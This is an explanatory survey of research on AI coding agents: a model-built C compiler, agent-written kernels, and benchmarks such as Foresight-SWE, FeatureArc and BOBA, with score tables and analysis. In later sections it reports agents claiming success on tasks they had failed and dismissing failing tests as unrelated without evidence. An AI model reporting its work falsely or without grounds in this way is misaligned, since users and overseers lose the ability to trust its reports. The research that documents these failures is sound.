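One fault affected division by a fixed number. The compiler treated many unsigned 32-bit values as if they fit in a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Results were correct for smaller values but could be wrong for larger ones. The C standard specifies the correct result, so this case is derivable. Regehr calls such faults basic and writes that, as far as he remembers, his group never found one like them in GCC.

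He then tested how hard they were to fix. He ran YARPGen until it found a failure, used another tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to fix, with access to trusted compilers but no other help. After 11 fixes, he found no failures in about 200,000 YARPGen programs or about 200,000 Csmith programs, although all the fixes had come from YARPGen's failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate on each kind of program was probably below one in 67,000.

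So the tracker supports Lattner's observation that the compiler failed outside its tests, but Regehr's experiment undercuts the stronger prediction that it couldn't generalise. The design wasn't hopelessly tied to its original tests, as he had thought it might be. A few mistakes had caused many failures, and an agent could fix those mistakes once it had examples. But the random programs use only part of C, and Regehr expects more bugs in the rest. He also had to discard one of Codex's fixes because the shortened program had no correct behaviour under the C standard.

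Random programs help human teams too. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes using them to test a compiler for machine-learning programs, and later having groups of AI agents extend the testing and write fixes. A team could automate most of Regehr's procedure in the same way. The procedure would be harder to copy for a restaurant app, because no trusted program can supply the correct refund.

### Attempts with later models

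The compiler was a research test of what a model could barely do in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6. Some of the compiler's limits were also easier to overcome than they seemed. Another developer's later version, *LCCC*, makes better use of the processor's fast storage, and the developer reports a speed within about 10% of GCC's on a program that finds prime numbers. Zhang built a different C compiler with the coding agent Copilot, and made the compiled programs much faster by pasting GCC's output into the prompts and telling the agent to match it.

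Agents have had more difficulty working on an established compiler. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (July 2026) gave agents 19 improvements that LLVM's developers had already made. No agent matched the humans on both the correctness and the usefulness of its changes. The agents often wrote rules that covered too few cases, or broke LLVM-specific conventions in ways the existing tests largely missed. These results closely match Lattner's criticism, even though LLVM has far more tests than most software.

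Agents have also written operating system kernels. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a small kernel from June that started and passed its own tests, but at that stage couldn't run any outside program. Kurtzer's *Ginux* reports a more ambitious project from October, in which a coding agent took eleven days to write a kernel that can run some existing Linux programs unchanged and start much of the Rocky Linux system. Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) gives its size as about 139,000 lines and its cost as about $8,000, less than half the cost of Carlini's compiler. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol.

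Gregory Kurtzer, a founder of the Linux distributions CentOS and Rocky Linux, guided the agent more closely than Carlini had. He set the architecture, decided what the kernel had to do at each stage, interpreted failures and accepted the results. He kept his code editor closed to avoid fixing anything by hand. According to Huxiu, he found that many faults produced believable output while violating Linux's rules, and he considered the project unsuitable for an unguided agent. The kernel supports little hardware, has had no independent security audit and remains a research prototype.

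With less guidance, a newer model produced nothing useful in one attempt. In a single weekend experiment described in *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) deliberately left GPT-6 Astra to choose its whole method for working on a variant of Python with different rules for variables and for running tasks in parallel. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, he judged that it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value".

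Luis Lavena's compiler for a new language, Jasper, is a more successful example of work without a complete reference. Lavena (2026) reports in *Jasper rough cut* that agents' work on the compiler in September cost $1,398 and took about two hours of his time a day. Part of that month's work was deciding how a function should treat a block of code that another function passes to it. In Crystal, a language Jasper is partly modelled on, a programmer has to read the whole function to find out how it treats the block. Lavena wanted the first line to show this, so the agents couldn't simply copy Crystal's behaviour.

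## Foresight-SWE: defects the task description does not mention

Most software work changes a program that people already use, and whoever asks for a change rarely lists everything it could break. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents anticipate the problems that aren't listed. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, released in November 2026, gives an agent a real task from a project's history. The person who originally did the task introduced a defect that somebody had to repair later. The agent has to do the same task without introducing that defect, which the task description does not mention.

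The eleven models in the study completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but only 14.8% without the later defect.

### 212 pairs of pull requests

Each item in the benchmark pairs two merged pull requests from the same project, one that introduced a defect and a later one that fixed it. Sometimes a maintainer had noted which earlier change caused the defect, but usually the researchers had to infer it. They took the lines that the fix changed or deleted, found which earlier pull requests those lines came from, and treated the one responsible for the most lines as the cause.

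This often finds the wrong pull request, because the last person to touch a line may only have moved it. On repairs whose origin a maintainer had named, 34% of the method's answers were wrong. Two language models then checked its answers, which reduced the error rate to 7.8%. A co-author who had not helped build the benchmark also checked a tenth of the pairs and confirmed 90.9% of those. If 8% of the pairs were wrong and agents failed all of them, the average score on the correct pairs would be about 16% instead of 14.8%, so the errors hardly affect the result.

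A language model also removed pairs in which the second pull request added a feature, or reversed a deliberate decision because users disliked it. No agent could foresee a maintainer's change of mind. With these pairs removed, most of the remaining special cases should be derivable or discoverable, and few should be ones that nobody had decided. Finally, the researchers ran the tests and kept a pair only if the tests for the repair failed on the human author's finished change and passed after the repair. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, 492 met every condition, and the benchmark uses 212 of them, from 35 repositories. More than half are in Python, and the rest are in JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

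The agent gets the code as it was before the first change and a description of only the first task. A language model wrote these descriptions, and further checks removed any that revealed the defect or prescribed the design that caused it. Hidden tests then score the agent's change, which fully succeeds only if it resolves the first task and also passes the tests for the later repair. Patel and colleagues call the share of tasks where an agent does both its "foresight resolve rate".

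The second pull request came a median of 88 days after the first, and in one case more than three years later. Most repairs were small, with a median of 15 edited lines compared with 99 for the original changes. A language model estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes.

### The Pytest change that broke conda

Pytest, a tool that runs tests for Python programs, searches a project's folders for test files. It should skip virtual environments, the folders that hold the packages a project uses, or it will also pick up those packages' tests. Until 2024 it recognised these folders by looking for any of six activation scripts in a subfolder named "Scripts" on Windows and "bin" elsewhere.

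*Support venv detection on Windows with mingw Python* (lazka, June 2024) reported that one version of Python for Windows uses a "bin" subfolder, so Pytest missed its environments. It suggested that Pytest could look in both subfolders, check first for a file named pyvenv.cfg, or drop the old check and look only for that file. One maintainer saw no reason not to switch to the simplest option, and another agreed that the file was sufficient. lazka also looked up the official definition of a Python virtual environment, which confirmed that every one contains the file.

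None of them thought of conda, a package manager whose environments don't have the file. According to the note that came with the repair, GitHub's *explicitly detect conda envs* (2024), the old check had recognised conda environments by accident because it looked for so many scripts. Pytest's release notes, copied in EduGit's *Update dependency pytest to v8*, date the release with the new features to 20 July and the repair to 24 July. By Patel and colleagues' count, the problem appeared 23 days after the merge and was repaired two days later. So most of the 23 days passed before the release, and users noticed the defect almost as soon as they had the new version.

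This is a discoverable case. To find the defect, an agent would have had to ask what else the old check recognised, or create a conda environment and try it. Agents can easily do either, but they need a reason to. Reading the task more carefully wouldn't have helped, and the official definition pointed to the wrong answer.

The scoring could also reject a safe solution to this example. Pytest's current test, in Debian's copy of the code, creates a folder with a conda history file and no activation scripts, and requires Pytest to skip it. An agent that added the check for pyvenv.cfg and kept the old check would have caused conda users no trouble, but it would fail this test. It would also fail the benchmark's hidden test if that test works the same way. The researchers had a language model screen out tests that demand one particular approach, but such tests are easy to miss.

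### The generator that was read twice

All eleven models failed on another example. Patel and colleagues don't name the library, but the details match attrs, which builds Python classes from lists of fields. Mandatory fields normally have to come before fields with default values. Users can also supply a callback, a function that attrs runs to change or reorder the fields. The library used to check the order before running the callback, so it rejected classes whose field order the callback would have corrected. The task was to move the check after the callback.

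Most callbacks return a list, which a program can read as often as it likes. But a Python function can also return a generator, which produces its items one at a time and can't start again. With the check in its new place, this happened:

1. The callback returns a generator that will produce the fields.
2. The order check reads all the fields, which uses up the generator.
3. The code that builds the class reads the generator again and gets nothing.

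The one-line repair, shown in Chromium's copy of the library, converts the callback's output into a tuple, a fixed sequence that later steps can read repeatedly. attrs' *Changelog* dates the new order check to 12 March 2025 and the restored support for generators to the next day. The repair note in CodSpeed's *Cope with `field_transformer` being a generator* (2025) calls the breakage inadvertent.

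The existing tests would not have revealed the defect. In Debian's copy of the relevant test file, only the test added with the repair uses a generator as its callback. The callbacks in the other tests return sequences that can be read more than once, so an agent that ran those tests would have seen them all pass. It was also not clear that attrs was meant to support generators. When the callback was introduced in 2020, the release notes described the result as a list.

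So the defect broke behaviour that had worked by accident, as in the Pytest case. The maintainers restored it because existing programs relied on it, even though the users would be at fault under a strict reading of the documentation. Any model that can write Python was trained on many generators, and the repair is trivial, so the missing step was probably considering what a user's callback might return.

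### What the eleven models scored

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, and the percentage it completed without the later defect.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it without the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9 | 17.0 |
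| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.5 | 15.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4 | 6.1 |

With 212 tasks, the top scores in the last column have a margin of error of about six points, so Opus 5's lead is uncertain. The gap between the two columns is far larger than this margin. Opus 5 completed 165 tasks, and in 113 of them its change failed at least one test for the later defect. A company that ran only the tests for the request and all the older tests would have found nothing wrong with those 113 changes.

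The models did worst on the defects that matter most for unsupervised work. They succeeded on 18.5% of tasks where the defect raised an error and 12.5% of those where the program kept running and gave a wrong result. Users may take longer to notice these silent defects, which made up 129 of the 212 defects. On the 35 defects that would take more than an hour to repair, the average success rate was 2.1%.

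Patel and colleagues also report how many of the tests for the later defect each model passed, whether or not it completed the task. On this measure Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest model in the table, scored 26%, ahead of Qwen3.8 Flash Next with 23%. An agent can pass some of these tests by doing nothing, so the weaker model's higher score doesn't mean it has more foresight. In attrs, for example, generators worked before the change, so an agent that did nothing would pass the generator test. The combined score is better because an agent can't raise it by leaving the work undone.

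### Recognising a defect and repairing it

An agent may leave a defect in its code because it didn't think of the defect, or because it couldn't write code that avoids it. To find out which, Patel and colleagues described each defect to five of the models and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and the lowest rate among the five was 86%. When the same five had to foresee the defect while doing the original task, they succeeded 19.9% of the time.

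This suggests that agents usually know how to write the repair but fail to recognise that it is needed. However, the two conditions differ in more than what the agents knew. The agents that received the description started from the code as it was just before the human repair, which already included the first change and anything else the project had merged since. They only had to make the second change. The others started from older code and had to make both changes, so an agent that foresaw the defect but got the main task wrong still failed.

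A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The five models completed the original task 74.5% of the time. If they had recognised every defect and repaired 91.2% of them, and if the two successes were independent, they would have done both in

0.745 × 0.912 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of cases. The extra work can therefore explain about 23 points of the 71-point gap. The other 48 points are hard to explain without a failure of recognition, although some may come from hidden tests that reject good alternatives. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the first task and the same starting code, and add one sentence about the defect for one of them.

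The 91.2% is also good news for automation because it supports the OpenAI team's policy of merging quickly and correcting faults later. People are often slow to correct faults. Patel and colleagues counted 947 bugs that the developers of Django, a Python framework for building websites, fixed between August 2021 and August 2026. The median fix came 5.3 days after the report, but for the 22% that took over a month, the median was 121 days. Agents that work around the clock could probably shorten both times.

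But users would then be doing the testing. That worked for Pytest and attrs, whose users are programmers who complained within days. A diner whose refund is wrong by €5 may never notice, and a complaint that the amount "looks odd" contains much less of the diagnosis than the descriptions in this experiment.

### Asking agents to look for special cases

Agents that can repair defects but don't look for them might do better if told to look. Patel and colleagues tested this with three models. In one version of the task, they also asked the agent to anticipate cases the description might not cover. Before, during and after the work, it was to read how other code used the part it was changing and think about inputs the description didn't name. They also asked it to stay within the scope of the task. In another version, they left the task unchanged but had the same agent review its finished change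 and repair any problems it found. A final version combined the two.

In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage completed without the defect.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 77.8 / 24.5 | 84.4 / 18.4 | 59.9 / 17.0 |
| Request to look for special cases | 75.5 / 32.6 | 82.6 / 31.6 | 44.8 / 13.7 |
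| Self-review | 68.4 / 35.9 | 69.8 / 24.1 | 57.1 / 18.4 |
| Both | 64.6 / 35.9 | 70.3 / 32.6 | 42.5 / 14.2 |

The paper's introduction credits Opus 5's gain of 11.3 points to the request, but its detailed results show that self-review produced it.

A few paragraphs of instructions were surprisingly effective for the two stronger models. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the defect on 28 more tasks and completed only four fewer. This suggests that the models can handle such cases, since the instructions did not tell them what to look for. Sonnet 5 did worse on everything except the tests for the later defect, perhaps because it tried to handle so many possibilities that it neglected the main task.

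Self-review had a larger downside. An example from aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, shows how such a trade-off can arise, although in that case the added request to look for special cases caused it. The original change fixed connections that the library released too early, but it blurred the difference between releasing a connection and closing it. Opus 5 made the same mistake when given only the plain task. With the added request, it avoided the mistake but then tidied up other code and broke the fix it had been asked to make.

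Whether self-review is worth using depends on which failures a company can catch. With self-review, Opus 5 failed 20 more of the original tasks, but the number of changes that completed the task and still contained the later defect fell from 113 to 69. A team with good tests for the requested behaviour would catch most of the 20 before release, but it would have no tests for the later defects. For such a team, self-review looks worthwhile even though it lowers the resolve rate, the usual measure.

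The gains may be smaller in ordinary work. Every task in this experiment had a defect to find, so a hint to look for one was always right. Most everyday changes have no such defect, and an agent that looks for one anyway may add code for cases that never occur. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't penalise this.

### Why the human authors score zero

This benchmark can't show that agents are less careful than people, because it includes only defects that the author of the first change and any reviewers missed. The tests for each repair had to fail on the author's version, so the human authors' foresight resolve rate is 0% by construction, lower than even the weakest model's.

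Suppose authors and reviewers together catch 95 of every 100 defects before a merge. The benchmark draws only on the other five. An agent that scores 14.8% on it might also catch all 95 of the defects that people catch, and replacing people with that agent would make the software better. But an agent with the same score might miss 30 of the 95, and the software would become much worse.

The opposite error is also possible. The hidden tests check for the defect in the human version, but an agent may design its change differently and introduce a defect that no human author made, which those tests could miss. To compare agents with people, somebody would have to give the same first tasks to engineers who didn't know the projects' later history, and then look for defects of every kind in both sets of changes.

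The scores show only that agents from this group, when working alone, reproduce most of the defects that a human team had already missed. So a company that replaced the author and the reviewers with these models couldn't count on them to prevent the defects that people miss.

The eleven models don't include some stronger ones that now exist, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models. Two small models of the same size give a faint hint about progress. Qwen3.8-27B completed 25.5% of the tasks, up from 18.4% for the older Qwen3.5-27B, but the combined score rose only from 6.1% to 7.6%. The leading models may well improve faster. Opus 5's gain from self-review also suggests that developers could raise the scores by training models to check their work this way without a prompt.

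### Twelve small repairs that 19 agents missed

Agents sometimes fail even when the task description states the problem and the repair is small. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, April 2026) analysed 19 agents' attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench checked by human developers. All 19 agents failed on the same 55 tasks. For 12 of these, the human repair changed no more than ten lines in a single file. The developers who checked the tasks had estimated that four of the 12 would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight less than an hour.

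The 12 repairs were not significantly larger than those in 25 tasks that every agent solved, but they had more fail-to-pass tests, 2.4 on average against 1.2. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' attempts and found that the agents had located the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. They attributed ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where in the program to make the repair or how far it should reach. In another task, the agent found a correct repair and then abandoned it. The last task required knowledge of the typesetting language TeX.

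Some of the 12 may not be solvable as written. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, or 25 to 50 of the 500. A task is especially likely to be among the 55 that no agent solved if its tests require something the description leaves out. Each agent tried each task only once, and the newest Claude model in the study was Opus 4.5, so later agents may have solved some of these tasks.

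One of the clearer examples comes from matplotlib, a Python library that draws charts. On some high-resolution screens, it doubles a chart's resolution for display. When a user saved such a chart, the library stored the doubled value, then doubled it again when the chart was loaded, so 200 dots per inch became 400, then 800. The human fix was three lines that saved the original value instead. The best agent understood the doubling and found the right file, but it tried to stop the doubling itself by editing four other files that control the display.

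That agent had a description of the symptom and still repaired the wrong part of the program. The 91.2% in Patel and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on how much of the cause each description revealed. "Conda environments are no longer detected" is nearly a diagnosis, but with "the resolution doubles every time I load the chart", the agent still has to work out which of several plausible places to change.

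## FeatureArc: extending a feature with no human check between stages

If nobody checks a misplaced repair like the one in matplotlib, the agent's next change builds on it. Foresight-SWE can't measure the effect of this, because every task starts from code that people wrote and ends after one change. Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong released a benchmark in October 2026 that tests agents over several changes. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents build features in stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code, and never told them whether the earlier stages worked. Ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the finished feature worked only 28.5% of the time.

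### From explaining each repair to sending the next request

The benchmark is part of a scale of four levels of delegation. At L1, the user explains each repair. At L2 and L3, the agent still gets some feedback on its failures. At L4, the user only sends the next request.

Suppose the restaurant app loses a cent when three people split €100.00. A user at L1 might write, "The shares add up to €99.99, so charge the first person one cent more." A user at L4 would write, "Now let diners add a tip." The agent would have to find the missing cent itself, or it would calculate tips from incorrect shares.

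L4 removes the person who tries the product between requests, but someone still decides what to build. Tencent already tested its models at the first three levels. It added L4 because failure reports hide whether an agent can find its own mistakes. Extensions are also a normal part of the work. In 43.5% of 8,728 coding sessions at Tencent, the user sent a follow-up message. About 18% of the first follow-ups asked for more functionality, and half added a constraint or clarified a requirement.

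### How the benchmark works

FeatureArc contains 73 features from 53 repositories, written in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each feature comes from the history of a real project, where developers added a first version and later extended it, over two to ten stages in total. Language models built much of FeatureArc, including the specifications, and people reviewed every task. Each specification states the requirements and the names and types the code must provide. The researchers validated each stage's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on the developers' own code.

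An agent then works through a feature like this:

1. It receives the repository as it was before the feature existed, and the specification for the first stage.
2. It has up to four hours to write and test its code, and decides for itself when the stage is done.
3. Hidden tests score the stage, but the agent doesn't learn the result.
4. The next specification arrives in the same session, and the agent continues with whatever code it has.
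5. After the last stage, a separate set of hidden tests checks the whole feature on the final code.

A stage passes only if the new behaviour works and the existing behaviour still works. Nine of the agents ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, so each score measures a model and its harness together.

### What the ten agents completed

In the table, the third column covers only runs in which every earlier stage had passed. The last column covers only stages that came after a failed one. All figures are percentages.

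| Model | First stage passed | Whole feature passed | Later stage passed, no failure so far | Earlier error never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6 | 49.3 | 79.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1 | 37.0 | 76.1 | 95.6 |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3 | 34.2 | 75.0 | 90.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4 | 31.5 | 72.0 | 94.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3 | 26.0 | 70.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 61.6 | 24.7 | 65.4 | 93.2 |
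| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6 | 23.3 | 66.2 | 97.1 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 90.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1 | 17.8 | 61.5 | 96.6 |
| All ten | 62.7 | 28.5 | 70.1 | 94.9 |

Even Claude Opus 5.5 failed to deliver more than half of the features. Most failures began in the first two stages. In 36.2% of all runs, the agent failed the first stage and never recovered. In another 20.7%, it first failed at the second stage, which is the first to build on the agent's own code. Of the 525 runs with any failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

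The last stage passed its own tests in 273 runs, but in 69 of those the feature as a whole did not work. A user who tried only the newest addition would often wrongly conclude that the whole feature worked.

### Why long features did worse than the arithmetic predicts

Suppose an agent passes the first stage with probability 0.627 and each later one with probability 0.701, the averages in the table. Its chance of passing all *n* stages is

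0.627 × 0.701ⁿ⁻¹

For two stages this gives 44%, and the agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features. For five stages it gives 15%, but on features with five or more stages the agents succeeded in 1.5% of runs (two out of about 130, both by Grok 4.7).

These long features averaged about six stages, for which the formula gives 11%, or 14 runs. Their length explains some of the shortfall, but the actual count of two is still far below 14.

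The data give little evidence that agents get worse as a session goes on. In runs that had not yet failed, between 66.6% and 77.7% of later stages passed, with no downward trend from the second stage onwards. The success rate was only five or six percentage points lower when the harness had summarised earlier parts of the session, or when the specifications had grown very long.

It seems more likely that the long features were harder at every stage. A 50% success rate per stage would be enough to explain their low completion rate, since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. The 70.1% average gives hard features less weight because it counts each run only until its first failure, and runs on hard features fail early. The formula also underestimates completion of medium-length features. It gives 26% for features with three or four stages, while the published totals imply that agents completed about 31%.

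The separate final test could also have contributed to the gap, since 11 of the 205 runs that passed every stage failed it. If all 11 were on long features, the final test alone would explain most of the gap, but that is very unlikely. There were also only about 13 long features, so a few very hard ones could have produced the result.

The multiplication predicts results better when every project has the same length. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, an Amazon study published in November, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. At each request, Claude Opus 5.5 had about a 2.8% chance of failing if it had not already failed in that chain. That predicts no failures in 0.972²⁰, or about 57%, of chains, and the actual figure was 55.7%.

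Even there, the average is a poor guide to any particular project. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and completed the same 46 others. If the models had failed independently, there would have been fewer than one chain of each kind. A company that gives an agent a long series of requests therefore needs to know what kind of project it has.

### How an early error spreads

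The new behaviour in a stage worked 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Hard features produce failures at every stage, so this difference doesn't prove that one error caused the next. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, and the rates were 72.6% after a pass and 29.0% after a failure. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the feature but not for the ability of the agent, since weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage.

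The researchers also had three language models trace the causes of the failures. In 72.9% of the later stages that failed, an earlier defect was at least partly responsible, and in 47.1% it was the whole cause. One researcher judged 90 of these cases without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on all of them.

Cuadron and Gupta ran a more controlled comparison with three models. For requests that came right after an error nobody had reported, they had the same model try again from the developers' correct code. The models failed 22 to 29% of these requests when working from their own faulty code and 6 to 14% when working from the correct code. The differences ranged from 9 to 19 percentage points, and the smallest could be due to chance. So errors do spread, but less than the gap in FeatureArc suggests. One reason may be that FeatureArc's stages all extend one feature, while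 only 29% of the Amazon requests used something the previous request had introduced.

The Amazon study also found that when the earlier code had passed its hidden tests, eleven models did only about one percentage point worse building on their own code than on code by the projects' developers. Agents' code therefore seems to be a sound foundation as long as it is correct. But the comparison leaves out the projects where a model never produced enough correct code to build on, which were 40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model.

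Two studies from earlier in the year found similar losses with older models. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Milestone* that agents scored above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep developing the same codebase. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoCode-Bench* that agents could solve 57% of their failed rounds if they started from a correct version of the code. The benchmark stops at the first failure and scores all later rounds as failed, so the 57% probably includes rounds the agents had not previously attempted.

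### Agents rarely notice their own errors

Agents in FeatureArc almost never recovered from a bad stage by repairing their earlier mistakes. In 94.9% of the nearly one thousand stages that followed a failure, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Once agents found an error, they usually fixed it, much as the models in Foresight-SWE could repair defects that someone had described to them.

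The agents' behaviour also hardly changed after a failure. For the nine agents in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was 4 to 18% higher after a failure than after a success. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing in both cases.

Better agents made fewer errors but were no better at noticing the ones they made. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 95.2% of its own errors, slightly more than the average. This may be partly because the errors it still made were harder to see.

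An agent may overlook its own error because it still has the misunderstanding that caused it. In the Amazon study, ten models judged finished code. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own faulty programs, but only 37 to 52% of the faulty programs by other models. The models didn't know who had written the code, so the most likely explanation is that they made the same assumptions when reviewing as when writing.

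Some models also seem not to use their full ability to correct errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made them more likely to correct it. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that training or a change in the harness could help. An instruction to retest every earlier stage is an obvious thing to try, given how much self-review helped Claude Opus 5 in Foresight-SWE.

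Users can't rely on the agent's closing message to alert them to a failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that explicitly state when they have finished, on tasks involving personal apps. When these agents failed, they reported success 75.8% of the time. These false reports were more common on easy tasks, where agents announced success after very little exploration.

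### What the agents' own tests were worth

In FeatureArc, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. But only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. After a failed stage, the figure fell to 24.5%. In the Amazon study, too, requests were only slightly more likely to succeed when the agents' own tests had passed. Agents failed 8.3% of those requests, compared with 8.6% of all requests.

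This can happen because an agent that mistakenly uses three shares of €33.33 will do so in both its code and its test.

Failing tests should have been more informative, but the agents usually dismissed them. In 367 stages the agent's last test run failed, and in 321 of these the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests, but the agents mostly had no evidence for them.

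Checking every acceptance criterion helped only a little. Stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 54.9% of the time when the agent's checks addressed all the criteria, against 42.1% when they addressed only some. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages that failed even though the agent had checked every criterion and seen its tests pass. Each of these stages either opened a feature or came directly after a passed stage. About a quarter of the failures came from a missed case or an incomplete implementation, and more than half came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

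One of the researchers checked a sample of 60 such stages, all of which the agents had failed, to see whether the agent could have known what the hidden test expected. The answer was derivable from the specifications in 46 stages; a specification stated it in 34 of these and implied it in 12. It was discoverable from the existing code in the other 14. None of the 60 stages needed a decision from the user.

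### How often new work broke old work

Agents could also fail by breaking something that had worked, though this was rare in FeatureArc. In 7.3% of the runs where each stage's new behaviour passed when the agent finished that stage, some of that behaviour no longer worked at the end. In 3.3% of the runs that ended with a complete new feature, the agent had broken something the project could do before.

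Other studies found that agents broke existing behaviour far more often. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents keep adding features but fail to prevent such breakage as the software grows. In the Amazon study, breaking existing behaviour was every model's most common first failure, and it happened at some point in 23 to 43% of attempts.

The number of stages explains much of the disagreement. Successful runs in FeatureArc averaged about two extensions, so a loss of 7.3% means each extension broke something about 3.7% of the time. At that rate, 19 extensions would break something in about half of all projects. The requests in the Amazon study were also easier, so agents failed less often for other reasons and breakage made up a larger share of failures.

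Agents in the Amazon study also had no memory of earlier requests. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to change functions it had added in the latest commit. It searched the project's history for behaviour it needed to preserve, found that the functions had "only just" been added, and decided that nobody could depend on them yet. It redesigned them, and two hidden tests from the earlier request failed. A note about who used the functions could have prevented this, which supports the OpenAI team's practice of keeping such knowledge in the repository.

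### Tencent's interest, strict tests and the missing human comparison

Tencent develops the Hunyuan models and uses FeatureArc to improve them. Hunyuan 4 Preview finished third, although its first-stage score was among the lower ones, and it was also one of the three models that labelled the agents' errors. These are reasons for some caution about the ranking, as is the margin of error on Hunyuan's 34.2%, which is about eleven points either way. The main findings are more reliable, because Claude Opus 5.5 leads Tencent's own model by 15 points and Amazon's researchers also found unnoticed errors and uninformative self-tests with different tasks and a different harness.

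Another objection is that the hidden tests require exact names and types, so a function that works perfectly but has the wrong name would fail. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the new behaviour failed in 1,304 stages, and in about 140 of these the tests couldn't compile because names, types or declarations didn't match. If all of those stages had otherwise been correct, the share that passed would rise from 50.4% to about 56%. Many of the mismatches were also real mistakes, because code won't run if it gets wrong a name that another part of the program uses. Three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one.

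Unfair tests could still inflate the figure for unnoticed errors, because they fail correct code and so leave the agent no error to notice. In the Amazon study, a model that reran doubtful cases attributed about a sixth of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

FeatureArc has no human comparison. The developers' code passes every test, but only because the researchers used that code to validate the tests. Those developers could also hear from users and colleagues between stages. A fair comparison would give engineers new to the project the same specifications, the same four hours per stage, and no information about the results. They might well lose a cent in the first stage too. It would be more interesting to know whether they would notice the mistake while adding tips, but nobody has measured this.

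### What one failure report changes

Few companies would extend a product ten times without hearing from users, so it matters how much an agent gains from being told that something is wrong. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average. In a related test with five models, the agents repaired 29 to 45% of their errors after one such message. They failed 3 to 12% of the next requests when the repair had worked, compared with 23 to 31% when it had not.

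The report doesn't have to be very accurate either. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, the share of completed projects fell by at most two percentage points. An automatic monitor that sometimes raises a false alarm could therefore replace some human checking. But the messages in this experiment came from hidden tests that already covered the failing case, whereas a monitor for the restaurant app would have to detect that €99.99 is wrong.

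More detailed reports have limits too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as FeatureArc, compared three ways of giving 12 models the same 61 tasks. The models completed 40.3% when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when a simulated user also reported failures. Working in stages is therefore not the problem in itself, and may help an agent concentrate. But only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct within two rounds of correction. The others often remained incorrect because the agent fixed the reported symptom but left something else broken.

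Models are improving quickly at this kind of work. In the Amazon study, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39.2% of the 20-request chains without any failure reports. Opus 5 (July) completed 61.6%, and Opus 5.5 (September) completed 66.7%. The chance of a first failure at each request fell from about 6% to less than 3% in four months. If it halved twice more, to about 0.7%, an agent would get through 20 requests without an error about 87% of the time. That would make unattended work practical for many ordinary projects, even if agents became no better at noticing their remaining errors.

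## Tests written by coding agents

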